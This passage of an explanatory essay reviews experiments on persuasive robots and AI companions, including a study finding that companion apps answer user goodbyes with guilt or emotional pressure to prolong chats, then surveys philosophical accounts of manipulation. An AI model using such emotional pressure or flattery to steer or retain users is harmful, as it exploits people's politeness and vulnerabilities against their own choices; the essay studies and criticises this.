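- Self-defeating jokes make fun of the joker.

Each style came in two versions, one about the students' own classmates and one about French politics. After each joke, the students wrote down whether it was funny and whether it was appropriate. They rated aggressive jokes funny most often, in about 61% of answers, compared with 39% for self-defeating ones. The topic made no significant difference to how funny students found the jokes, but they were more likely to find the jokes about classmates appropriate than the political ones.

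Students preferred a robot that teased their friends, but Velentza and Bosser had first held a workshop to find out what the group already joked about, and the people concerned had agreed that the stories were funny and acceptable. A robot that teased a stranger in a shop could get a very different reaction. The experiment also used only one joke for each combination of style and topic, so students may have preferred the aggressive jokes because those two happened to be good. The robot asked nothing of the students, so their answers show what they liked but not whether the jokes would influence their choices.

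Velentza and Bosser also cite a review by Oliveira and colleagues, which found that humour generally improves people's impressions of robots, though the results are inconsistent and the methods have weaknesses. That finding is encouraging for designers if jokes influence choices by making people like the robot. But a better impression does not necessarily lead to a different choice, as the coffee and card experiments show.

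### Joking after a mistake

Robots could also use jokes to keep people's trust after making a mistake. Ushijima and colleagues cite research in which people judged a service robot more favourably if it responded to a minor failure with humour instead of a standard reply. But Velentza and Bosser write that a joke after a serious failure may make people more frustrated or distrustful.

*Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust* (2026) describes a plan to test this in a simulated warehouse. A robot will bring numbered boxes, and participants will accept or reject each one. In some sessions, the robot will deliver a box late, and the participant will lose a few points. In others, it will bring the wrong box, and the participant will lose more. It will then apologise either plainly or with a joke. The researchers will survey people beforehand to choose the joke.

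The experiment varies the kind of apology and the seriousness of the mistake separately, so it can test whether jokes help after small errors and hurt after large ones. But because the robot will apologise to everyone, if people trust it equally after both kinds of apology, the researchers won't know whether both restored trust or neither did.

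## How far do a robot's approval and warmth move people?

Experiments on robots' approval have produced clearer results than those on their jokes, although people often responded more to disapproval than to praise. The results for warmth are more mixed. Warmth can make people like a robot without making them do what it asks, and people sometimes resist a robot with livelier expressions more than a less expressive one.

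### Praise and disapproval

*The Power of Negative Feedback from an Artificial Agent* (Midden and Ham, 2014) reviews four studies in which people programmed a simulated washing machine while an iCat commented on how much electricity their settings would use. The iCat, made by Philips, is a stylised cat's head that can speak and move its lips, eyes and eyebrows. In the studies, it used six favourable remarks, such as "fantastic", and six unfavourable ones, such as "awful".

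In the first study, with 33 people, those who heard the cat's comments saved more energy than those who saw only an electricity meter. They changed their settings most after the cat disapproved. In the next study, the cat gave some participants only praise and others only disapproval. A comparison group got no comments from the cat, but their screen turned green with a pleasant ring or red with a buzzer. The cat's disapproval again had the strongest effect, while praise seemed to make people use slightly more energy.

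A later study with 73 students measured how an energy score changed from one choice to the next. The score fell by 0.16 on average after disapproval and by 0.05 after praise. Praise did even less when students had to get the clothes clean as well as save energy. Midden and Ham suggest that people take praise as a sign that they have already saved enough energy, so they turn to their other goal. A kitchen robot that praises healthy choices might therefore influence its owner less than one that disapproves of unhealthy ones.

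These comparisons may be flawed, because praise and disapproval presumably followed different choices. Someone who has just chosen a very hot wash has much more room to improve than someone praised for choosing a cool one, so disapproval could seem to work better even if everyone ignored it. But the red and green screens had the same bias, and the advantage of red over green was not statistically significant. So this flaw probably doesn't explain most of the effect of the cat's disapproval.

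Part of the effect may come from learning rather than from a wish to please the robot cat. In a study with 120 people, disapproval had a bigger advantage over praise when similar washes followed one another, so that people could apply the lesson immediately. The experimenters had also asked participants to save energy, so the cat was helping them with a goal they had already accepted. Because of this, and because the laundry was imaginary, the study doesn't show whether the cat's disapproval could talk someone out of a hot wash they really wanted.

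Robots can also show coldness by leaving someone out. *Scammed By Robots* (Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 2025) describes an experiment in which two robots tossed a ball mostly to each other, and the people they left out felt ostracised. In a follow-up, people excluded by robots later complied more with another human, apparently because they wanted to feel that they belonged. A study that measured only compliance with the robots would have missed this effect.

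### Encouragement to take risks

In *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues (2021) tested whether a robot can encourage people to take risks. They had 180 psychology students play a computer game in which each key press inflated a balloon and earned a penny. Players could stop at any point and bank the money, but if the balloon burst first, they lost that balloon's money.

Each student had 30 balloons to pump. A third of the students played alone, and another third played beside a Pepper robot that explained the rules and then stayed silent. For the rest, Pepper also made encouraging remarks, such as "Why did you stop pumping?", if they stopped before 50 pumps or the balloon burst.

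Students whom Pepper encouraged pumped the balloons 1.23 times as much as those who played alone and burst 1.38 times as many. The silent robot made almost no difference. People tend to take more risks when other people are merely present, so Hanoch and colleagues suggest that students did not feel the silent robot was judging them.

The encouraged students also earned about 1.2 times as much as those who played alone, because cautious players could earn more by pumping more. Each balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from the 1st to the 128th, so someone who plans to pump *n* times keeps the money with probability (128 − *n*)/128 and earns *n*(128 − *n*)/128 pence per balloon on average. This average is highest at 64 pumps, at 32 pence. Going from 40 pumps to 50 raises it from 27.5 pence to about 30.5. The robot was pushing cautious players towards the best strategy, although the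 same encouragement at a slot machine would cost them money.

Hanoch and colleagues suggest that the robot's encouragement overrode what students learned from their losses. Students who played alone pumped about a fifth less after a balloon burst, while the encouraged students did not cut back. But students with the silent robot didn't cut back significantly either, so encouragement can't fully explain the difference.

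Liking probably doesn't explain the result, because students rated the encouraging robot about as favourably as the silent one. They may have taken its questions as hints about how to play, especially since the same robot had explained the rules. No group read the questions on a screen, so we don't know whether the robot's body and voice contributed anything.

### Social cues and authority

In *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots* (2018), Aimi Ghazali and colleagues compared three advisers: an artificial agent that was not a robot, a robot with a human-like face that spoke and blinked, and a robot that also moved its head, changed its facial expression and spoke with emotion. The more expressive robot provoked more reactance, the urge to resist pressure, especially in people who felt involved in the task. If people respond to robots as social partners, we might instead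 expect a more expressive robot to be more persuasive.

The kind of expression also matters. In *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction*, Ghazali's group had people play a game with advice from SociBot, a robot that can display different faces. A friendlier face made the robot more persuasive and more trusted, and provoked less reactance. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) also cites several experiments in which gaze, gestures and facial expressions made robots more persuasive.

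These results can fit together. Livelier expression may make the robot's attempt to influence someone more obvious, while a friendly face may make it seem less threatening. People can also feel reactance and still comply. A designer who wants compliance therefore can't assume that more human-like behaviour will either help or backfire.

Giving a robot authority seems to make it less persuasive. U of T Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* (2021) describes a study in which Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat of the University of Toronto had 32 volunteers take memory and attention tests with a Pepper robot. Pepper was the experimenter for some volunteers, while for others Saunderson was the experimenter and Pepper was a helper on the participant's level. In both roles, Pepper offered money for correct answers in one set of tests and threatened to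 take money away for wrong answers in another.

Hopkin gives an example from one of the tests in *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*. A participant followed a list of directions in their head and guessed they had ended up in row 6 of a grid. The robot, Pepper, said it thought they were in row 7, and the participant then had to choose a final answer. Participants were generally less willing to follow such suggestions when Pepper was in charge, and men seemed particularly averse to a robot with authority.

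Saunderson suggests that people may not accept a robot as a legitimate authority, as Hashemian had suspected when planning the Lisbon experiments. A robot in charge may also threaten people's status or independence. But participants were alone with Pepper when it was the experimenter, while Saunderson was present when it was the helper, so some people may have been more cooperative with the helper because a human was watching. The finding about men is also only suggestive, because the study had just 32 participants.

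### Do people return a robot's favours?

People often feel they should return a favour, and earlier research suggested that they feel this towards computers too. In *Can a Robot Bribe a Human?*, Sandoval, Brandstetter and colleagues (2016) tested whether a robot could exploit this feeling. Sixty people each played 20 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a Nao robot and earned 50 cents for each win. With half of them, the robot deliberately lost about five rounds by changing its hand after seeing theirs, which gave them 20–25% more money.

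After the game, the robot asked people to describe printed icons so that it could add them to its database. The job was tedious, with 150 icons, but people could stop whenever they liked. Almost everyone agreed to help, whether or not the robot had bribed them by letting them win. But those it had bribed described an average of 5.5 icons, compared with 10.1 for the others.

The effect of the robot's bribe seems to have depended on how blunt the robot was. With some participants it was blunt, telling them during the game "I need your help later" and afterwards asking for help. With others it was indirect, for example telling those it had bribed to enjoy the extra money. When the robot was indirect, people described about seven icons whether or not it had bribed them. When it was blunt, those it had bribed described 3.7 and the others 13. A gift may make people less willing to help when the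 giver makes it obvious that they expect something in return.

This explanation is tentative, because there were only 15 people in each group. The researchers excluded one unbribed participant, who described 59 icons, because a single extreme result could distort the averages. People may also have helped the bribing robot less because they thought it was faulty. In interviews, three participants called its behaviour strange or a malfunction, and none of the participants connected the free wins with the later request.

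People rated the bribing robot slightly more likeable than the honest one (4.4 out of 5 compared with 4.2), yet they did less for it. Only two of the 30 people it had bribed wrote that they wanted to return the favour. If free money creates so little sense of debt to a robot, a joke probably creates even less. So if a robot's jokes do influence people, liking or distraction is a more plausible explanation than debt.

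A robot that does people favours can also lose their goodwill quickly. Heimann Saadon and colleagues had 48 people gamble for chocolate coins with a robot adviser. It gave some of them nine good tips and then a bad one that lost them all their winnings. The bad tip worsened their opinion of the adviser and, at least temporarily, of robots in general.

### Arguments and compliments from a language model

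The robots described so far followed scripts, but a robot running on a language model can respond to what a person says. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* reports a pilot study in which a Pepper robot controlled by a version of GPT-4 tried to change 12 people's decisions. The participants divided 100 Swiss francs among three invented charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects, and 400 grams of food among five kinds of ingredient. After each division, the robot argued for whichever option had received the least, and the participant then decided again.

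In the donation task, the robot usually asked for ten francs more for the neglected charity. When it appealed to the urgency of health crises, for example, it suggested giving 50 francs to the health charity, 30 to an education charity and 20 to an environmental one. Its first argument was usually brief, and it went into more detail only if the participant asked. It also complimented people throughout, telling one participant it was great that they supported environmental projects.

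Six of the 12 people moved money as the robot suggested. Seven changed the school timetable and nine changed the meal, so the robot succeeded in 22 of 36 attempts. These figures are very uncertain. If half of a random sample of 12 people change their minds, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 79%.

The study also had no group that reconsidered its choices without hearing the robot's arguments, so some people might have evened out their choices simply because they had a second chance. Because the charities were invented, changing a donation cost participants nothing, and agreeing may have been the easiest way to finish the conversation. One participant followed all three of the robot's suggestions but said it was not persuasive at all. The robot didn't seem to change anyone's broader attitudes to the topics.

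The robot complimented people whether or not they followed its advice, so the compliments were an unconditional reward. Everyone received both compliments and arguments, so we can't separate their effects. The experimenters could separate them by having the robot give everyone the same arguments but compliment only half the people.

Vonschallen and colleagues, from the same research group, report a larger experiment with an online chat program instead of a robot. The 113 participants made decisions about fitness, food and investments, and discussed them with an agent running on GPT-4. Information about the user, such as demographic details and transcripts of earlier conversations, made the agent more persuasive, and so did detailed information about the options. Instructions to be outgoing and assertive made no significant difference, although the researchers note that this part of the test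 was weaker.

So for a companion robot, knowing its owner may matter more than having a charming personality. It could learn far more about someone over a year at home than the chat agent did in a short experiment. Both experiments used GPT-4, an old model by current standards, so they may underestimate what a robot with a newer model could do.

### What happens when users say goodbye?

Researchers decide when a laboratory experiment ends, but a companion program may influence someone for months. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users try to stop talking. In three sets of conversations with chatbots, users said goodbye instead of just closing the program in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

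De Freitas and colleagues then checked how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user, chatting for four exchanges and then saying goodbye, 200 times with each app. Five of the apps used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to keep the user talking in 374 of their 1,000 replies. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did this.

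Because the users were simulated and the chats were short, the figures describe what a new user would encounter. They can't be used to tell what happens after a year of conversation, or whether the companies intended these replies. Three of the apps offer many characters, and a possessive character might resist a goodbye because that is its role. Still, companies can test their own products for such replies, and they earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or purchases when users stay.

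De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion program for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The program answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies based on those from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

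| The program's reply to a goodbye | Average time the user stayed | Average messages the user sent | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| It objects that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
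| It exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye did. De Freitas and colleagues report that such replies raised engagement by up to 14 times. That figure can't refer to time, which rose about sixfold at most, while the number of messages rose much more. Even the most effective reply kept people for only about a minute and a half, though this could add up if repeated every evening.

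The ordinary goodbye was also friendly, wishing the user a calm and peaceful day, yet people left soon after it. So the manipulative replies must have added something besides friendliness. Some left the conversation unfinished by mentioning "one more thing", and it would be odd not to ask what it was. An innocent question about the user's plans might also have kept people for a while, but De Freitas and colleagues did not test one.

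Enjoyment doesn't seem to explain why people stayed. In another experiment with 1,160 people, De Freitas and colleagues compared the "one more thing" reply with an ordinary goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The reply made people more curious but didn't make them expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation more. It worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15, so it didn't depend on a long acquaintance.

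Anger helped explain why people wrote more after the manipulative replies, as some were telling the program off, but it didn't explain why they stayed longer. Guilt didn't explain any of the effects, even though some replies seemed intended to cause it. That may be because participants had used the program for only 15 minutes. Someone who had talked to it every night for a year might react differently.

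Many people were also being polite. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which someone had written back after a manipulative reply. About 43% answered courteously, and about 75% repeated that they were leaving. One reassured the program that it had been "more than enough". This fits the idea that people apply social rules to machines, since they don't need to excuse themselves before closing a program.

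People rated the reply that kept them longest as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye, but it did not make them more likely to want to quit the app. Companies therefore can't rely on customers' complaints to learn which tactics work best. The needy and possessive replies, however, could drive customers away.

### Do users become emotionally dependent?

Emotional dependence means relying on a robot or program for emotional support and finding it hard to stop. Staying another minute after saying goodbye is not dependence, and neither is talking to a companion every day, since people do many things daily that they could easily stop. Following users for months would give better evidence, because it could show whether they try to cut down and fail, or spend less time with their friends.

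Losing a companion can also show how much someone relied on it. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which users of the companion app Replika reported reactions similar to grief after it removed its erotic role-play feature. This is good evidence that some users had become strongly attached, but not of how common such attachment is, because people who are upset are more likely to speak up. Grief also doesn't prove harm, since people grieve for pets that were good for them.

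De Freitas and colleagues also cite evidence that talking to AI companions can relieve loneliness. That relief may be why a companion is hard to give up, so a product could help someone and make them dependent at the same time. Owners of a companion robot could also lose it if the company changes the software or closes down, as Jibo's owners found.

### What carries over from apps to robots?

The evidence from apps is relevant to companion robots, but there are reasons not to apply the numbers directly. An app user has a clear way to leave by saying goodbye and closing the app. The owner of a home robot may just walk into the kitchen, and the robot will still be there when they come back. With a robot, the more important moment may be when it starts a conversation, as when Robbie asks about exercise.

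Anger may also affect engagement with robots and chatbots differently. An irritated reply to a chatbot counts as another message and so raises the app's engagement figures, but an irritated robot owner may end the interaction by putting the robot away.

If an app writes that it is grabbing the user's arm, the user can laugh and close it, but a robot that really held on to someone would be using physical force. A less extreme robot might follow its owner to the door, look sad or whimper, which might be harder to ignore than a line of text. Franklin and Ashton's evidence suggests that a physical body increases compliance, but Ghazali's experiments give some reason to expect more resistance as well.

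A company's incentives depend on how it makes money. A firm that sells a robot for a single payment gains little if the buyer talks to it for another ten minutes. If the buyer pays a monthly subscription, the firm has much the same reason as an app company to make its product hard to give up.

Age also matters, particularly for toys. De Freitas and colleagues' participants were adults, in their forties on average, who could recognise and mock a clingy reply. Hanoch and colleagues cite research in which young children gave wrong answers under pressure from a group of robots, while adults resisted. So a child may find it much harder than these adults did to leave a toy that asks them to stay.

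## What separates manipulation from persuasion?

Whether a clingy goodbye is manipulative depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers have mostly tried to work out using examples about people. In an example by Anne Barnhill, a woman called Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend together, he keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel very guilty, and he thinks she should feel guilty. Janice cancels the trip.

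The philosopher Michael Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, agrees with Barnhill that the father manipulated Janice, but it is hard to say what made his influence manipulative. He told no lies, hid nothing and left her free to go, and she arguably ought to consider her parents' fear. Philosophers have several accounts of manipulation, which lead to different conclusions about him.

What manipulation is and why it is wrong are separate questions. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds a third, which is when it might still be justified. Treating these as one question can lead to a conclusion few people would accept. If we define manipulation as any influence other than rational persuasion or coercion, and also say that it is always wrong, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody may ever influence anyone except by reasoning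 with them.

### Does manipulation bypass reason?

Rational persuasion works through a person's reasoning, so it is natural to think that manipulation bypasses it. The clearest example is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes people go out and buy a drink. Real subliminal messages are probably much weaker, but if they did work this way, hardly anyone would deny that they were manipulative.

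But if manipulation had to bypass the target's reasoning completely, very little else would count. Someone who gives in to nagging, flattery or a guilt trip has usually thought about what to do. None of the ten tactics that open the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation would qualify.

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) tests looser versions of the idea by looking for a counterexample to each. He imagines a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The trick depends on the voters' reasoning, since they must infer that the politician shares their values. So perhaps manipulation disrupts reasoning instead of avoiding it. For example, officials might frighten the public before proposing a security law, leading people to give safety too much weight.

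But a manipulator can exploit an existing flaw in someone's thinking without disrupting anything. Gorin describes a doctor who has decided not to give a 90-year-old patient an expensive treatment but wants to stay on good terms with her. The doctor tells her that 10% of patients die, instead of saying that 90% survive, and she turns the treatment down. Both figures are true. The doctor has only exploited the fact that people react differently to the same risk when it's worded differently.

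Gorin describes a case that challenges an even broader definition, in which manipulation stops people's reasoning from working properly, whoever caused the fault. Someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie and spends two months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust, but has to leave the country before telling the lie. If you later read about the plan in their diary, you could reasonably conclude that they had been manipulating you all along, even though every argument was good and your reasoning worked perfectly.

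Defining manipulation as any influence that isn't rational has the opposite problem of being too broad. Graphic pictures of what smoking does aren't obviously manipulative, even though they may tell smokers nothing new. Neither is asking someone to imagine being treated the way they treat others, even though this appeals partly to feeling.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a more careful version from Massimo Renzo. On his view, manipulators intentionally interfere with a person's efforts to respond to the reasons they have, so that the person either does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. Manipulation therefore works against a person's reasoning but doesn't have to stop it. The account is hard to test, though, until we know which reasons matter, since people have moral reasons, selfish reasons and reasons they don't know about.

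### Trickery and fitting emotions

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from the idea of leading someone astray. He compares a manipulator to someone adjusting the levers of a machine. A person's levers are belief, desire and emotion, and to manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from its ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

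Noggle's main example is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who manipulates Othello in several ways at once. In Noggle's reading, Iago plants suspicions about Othello's wife, draws attention to a misplaced handkerchief, and stirs up a jealousy that ends in murder, all without telling an outright lie. Lying is just one way to manipulate someone, so the account explains why lies, insinuations and temptations all seem to belong together.

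It also explains why influencing someone's emotions is not manipulative in itself. Fear is the right response to an approaching tornado, and someone who feels none probably hasn't grasped the danger. Noggle gives the example of describing starving children vividly so that the listener feels sad enough to give their suffering the importance it deserves. The description may contain no argument, but it brings the listener closer to seeing the situation as it is.

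An emotion can fail to fit because it is wrong for the facts. In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and some disappointment would be reasonable. Paul dislikes her, so he tries to make their friend Peter angry with her instead. An emotion can also fail to fit because it has no bearing on the decision, even if it suits the facts. Jill has good reason to worry that her employer may cut jobs. Jack reminds her of this while they are arguing about whose family to visit for the holidays, because she is easier to bully when she is anxious.

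There is no agreed standard for how afraid, guilty or angry someone should be. Noggle therefore uses the influencer's own standard, so an influencer manipulates someone by trying to put them in a state that the influencer thinks is faulty. He compares this to lying, where someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is mistaken but not a liar.

On this account, Janice's father did not manipulate her, because he thinks her guilt is appropriate. Noggle accepts a similar result for advertisers who believe their own exaggerated claims, though he doubts there are many of them. He adds that sincere influence can still be wrong in other ways, as when a racist sincerely tries to make others afraid. Philosophers who find this too lenient can use an objective standard, as Jason Hanna does. The father would then be manipulating Janice if her guilt was excessive, but anyone who honestly misjudged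 how worried a friend should be would also be manipulating that friend.

Some pressure seems manipulative without involving a trick. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes Mark, a terrible cook who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. If she has good reason to believe him, her alarm is justified and eating the lunch is sensible, so Mark has not misled her about her situation.

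### Pressure short of coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) put manipulation partway between persuasion and coercion. In their example, a doctor makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but agrees in order to keep a good relationship with the doctor. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult, so the doctor has not coerced the patient. Mark's threat is more serious and may be coercion. A husband who threatened only to sulk would be doing something close to what the doctor did.

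This account fits Janice's father well, but it does not fit Iago, who misleads Othello without attaching a penalty to any choice. Most philosophers who discuss pressure therefore treat it as just one kind of manipulation. Some pressure also doesn't seem manipulative. A library that fines people for returning books late puts pressure on them, but nobody would call that manipulation. Joel Rudinow (1978) argues that pressure is manipulative only if it is aimed at a supposed weakness that the manipulator expects will make the target give in. The library isn't doing that, but the doctor is if they are counting on the patient's timidity.

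The simplest definition that covers both Iago and the doctor is that manipulation is either trickery or pressure, but this doesn't explain why we use the same word for such different things. Noggle (2025), whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, suggests that both cause people to make mistakes. Trickery gives them a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure makes them act against their own better judgement, as when a parent buys a phone just to stop the nagging, despite thinking it a bad idea.

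But giving in to pressure is not always a mistake. Someone facing a week of sulking over the choice of a restaurant may correctly decide that the restaurant isn't worth it. Noggle's 1996 paper explains sulking differently. Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks so that she will feel sorry for him and give his wishes more weight than their agreement allows. This is trickery because it distorts what she pays attention to. So sulking may count as trickery only when it works through sympathy, rather than by being unpleasant to live with.

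### Is manipulation always hidden?

Another explanation of what is wrong with the plan to win your trust for a later lie is that you didn't know about it. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of.

Defenders of this account imagine a woman who wants to drink less and worries about her weight. Her friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she decides not to drink that evening. The articles are true, her decision is sensible and nobody has pressured her, but she might well feel manipulated if she found out. Her friends' secrecy explains that reaction, while Noggle's account does not, because they weren't trying to lead her astray.

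Influence can be open even if the person doesn't fully understand how it works. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may know little about the psychology of disgust, but can easily guess that the picture is meant to discourage smoking. If it turned out that drinks companies had paid for the pictures to get smokers to switch to alcohol, the smoker would have a much better reason to feel manipulated.

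But some manipulation is open. Janice could see what her father was doing, and a teenager who nags for a phone openly wants one. Klenk repeats a harsher example from Gorin, in which a recovering alcoholic and a colleague are competing for a promotion. The colleague drinks in front of the recovering alcoholic, offers drinks and praises the pleasures of drunkenness, without hiding the purpose. The recovering alcoholic relapses and loses the promotion.

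Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that people who know what someone is doing to them can factor it into their decision. On this view, if they can't resist, the other person has coerced them, and if they can resist but give in, they have made their own decision for a bad reason. This position is consistent but implausible, because it implies that an open guilt trip is never manipulation and that offering a drink to someone who can't resist it is coercion, even though the offer contains no threat.

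Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. A car salesperson might appeal to a buyer's pride by mentioning what colleagues will think of the car. If the buyer sees through this, the account implies that the salesperson has not manipulated anyone, even though they would have done the same with a less observant customer. Klenk worries that this makes victims responsible for noticing manipulation. This objection seems weaker than the one about the guilt trip. We say that a liar whom nobody believes has lied but not deceived anyone, and we can similarly say that the salesperson tried to manipulate the buyer and failed.

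Perhaps manipulators have to hide only their intentions. Radim Belohrad argues that they always pretend to have different intentions from their real ones. Iago and the person preparing to lie to you do this, but the nagging teenager doesn't.

### Not caring about good reasons

Gorin explains the planned lie by saying that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good. Often a bad reason works best, but sometimes a good one does. He imagines a presidential candidate whose only real aim is to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she can't win on that issue alone, so she adopts whatever other policies are most popular and argues well for them. Even if those policies are right, Gorin thinks she has manipulated the people who vote for her because of them.

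Under Klenk's definition, people act manipulatively if they try to get someone to do, think or feel something and disregard whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. A persuader wants the other person to see the reasons and would give up a method that didn't help with that, while a manipulator would keep using it as long as it worked. Klenk compares this to bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes as talk by someone who doesn't care whether what they say is true.

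Unlike an account based on faulty beliefs, Klenk's can cover a manipulator who uses sound arguments. It also covers both trickery and pressure, whether or not they are hidden, so it is the most successful attempt here to find what all the examples share. On this definition, a parent who cares a great deal about a child's good is still manipulative if they get the child to go to bed without trying to show the child the reasons for going, even if the child has such reasons.

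However, the definition covers much ordinary behaviour. Klenk accepts that lovers, parents and bantering friends can all manipulate each other, often innocently. The definition also seems to cover dressing up for a job interview, if the applicant doesn't care whether the suit gives the interviewer any reason to hire them. Klenk can reply that calling something manipulation does not condemn it. But then we need a further theory to identify objectionable manipulation, which was a large part of what we wanted the definition for.

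Janice's father was also less clearly careless in this way than Klenk suggests. He may have believed that his fear gave her a real reason to stay at home, and spoken as he did to help her see that reason. To apply the definition, we would have to know whether he would have said the same thing if he had thought his fear gave her no reason to stay.

### How much reflection is enough?

Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, suggests that words or actions are manipulative when they do not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's ability to think a choice over. On this view, telling a customer that an offer ends in five minutes can be manipulative even if the deadline is real and nothing is hidden, because the customer gets very little time to think.

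Klenk objects that much unreflective influence isn't manipulative. Someone who shouts at a stranger about to step in front of a bus wants a quick reaction, not careful thought. Sunstein could answer that a shout engages reflection as much as it should in an emergency. But then his definition depends on the word "sufficiently", and to apply it we must already know how much reflection people owe each other.

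The definition confuses what manipulation is with when it is acceptable. Suppose the police trick a kidnapper into revealing where the victim is. It seems natural to call this justified manipulation. But if the police owed the kidnapper no chance to reflect in that situation, the definition implies that they engaged his reflection sufficiently and so didn't manipulate him.

In his 2025 book, *Manipulation*, Sunstein doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks an approximate one is enough for his main proposal, a legal right against certain forms of manipulation. In his own summary of the book, *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, he is concerned with influences that don't give people "a fair shot at making deliberate choices". A Next Big Idea Club digest of the book calls manipulation trickery,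 which is closer to Noggle's account. "Fair" raises the same difficulty as "sufficiently", but judges may be able to work with it, as they already do with words like "reasonable".

Other philosophers have given up on defining manipulation. Felicia Ackerman (1995) argues that no single feature is necessary or sufficient to make an influence manipulative. Cohen develops this view in his 2025 book. He thinks we call an influence manipulation when it seems apt to compare it to operating a machine, and that the comparison becomes more apt as certain features add up. These features include exploiting someone's vulnerabilities, not being open, having effects the person doesn't want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. Janice's father exploited a vulnerability but was open about it, so on this view his case would fall somewhere in the middle.

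This matches the way people argue about such cases, but it does not settle them. Barnhill's practical suggestion is to ask which feature of an influence made someone call it manipulative, and then whether that feature is objectionable. People can agree that the father shouldn't have made Janice feel so guilty even if they never agree on what to call it.

### Can people manipulate without meaning to?

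For Noggle, manipulation requires an intention to lead someone astray. One advantage of this view is that manipulators, at least, can know they are manipulating, so it makes sense to tell them not to. It also means that a child who sulks because they sincerely think their wishes matter more than anyone else's is selfish but not manipulative.

Kate Manne (2014) gives an example that suggests manipulation need not be consciously intended. Joan sends extravagant presents to relatives who, she thinks, don't pay her enough attention. The presents make them feel guilty and seem meant to, but Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Marcia Baron (2014) argues that for manipulation, it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how you get them to do it. Klenk agrees that people can manipulate unconsciously, because someone set on getting their way may never consider whether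 they are giving reasons.

Manne's example is convincing. People sometimes realise after an argument that they were being manipulative, which would be hard to explain if manipulation were always deliberate. But even Joan wants something from her relatives. It would be odd to call it manipulation if someone burst into tears with no wish to influence anybody and a friend changed their plans as a result. So the disagreement is about whether manipulators must intend to mislead or pressure people, or only to get their way.

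### Why is manipulation wrong?

Harm is the most obvious explanation of the difference. Manipulators can take people's money, trap them in bad relationships or, like Iago, ruin their lives. Sunstein points out that people who are manipulated may make choices that serve the manipulator's welfare instead of their own.

But people can object to manipulation that does no harm. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan discusses the scene in which Tom Sawyer, who has to whitewash a fence, pretends to enjoy it so much that his friends pay to do the work for him. Nobody is worse off, and Greenspan suggests that the trick might be benign. Some readers will still feel that Tom took advantage of his friends, and harm can't explain that feeling. It also can't explain what was wrong with giving you two months of good advice as preparation for a lie that never came. Harm makes manipulation worse, but it probably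 doesn't fully explain what is wrong with it.

Another candidate is autonomy, a person's ability to run their own life according to their own judgement. Susser and colleagues regard its loss as a deeper harm than any economic loss. This fits their definition well, because people can't judge an influence they don't know about.

Sarah Buss (2005) is sceptical, arguing that targets of manipulation still make their own choices, and that someone who values their autonomy would not want to avoid all manipulation, since it plays a large part in falling in love. A defender can reply that false beliefs make people less able to reach their chosen goals, even if they still make their own choices. This reply works well for trickery but less well for Janice, who knew all the facts and could still have gone to New York.

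Noggle thinks manipulation is wrong because it is disrespectful. Rational people aim to have true beliefs and to act on their best judgement, and their emotions connect them to what they care about. A manipulator tries to defeat those aims, and so treats the person as less than a person. Renzo adds that manipulators use a person's ability to respond to reasons as a tool for their own ends, rather than simply pushing the person aside.

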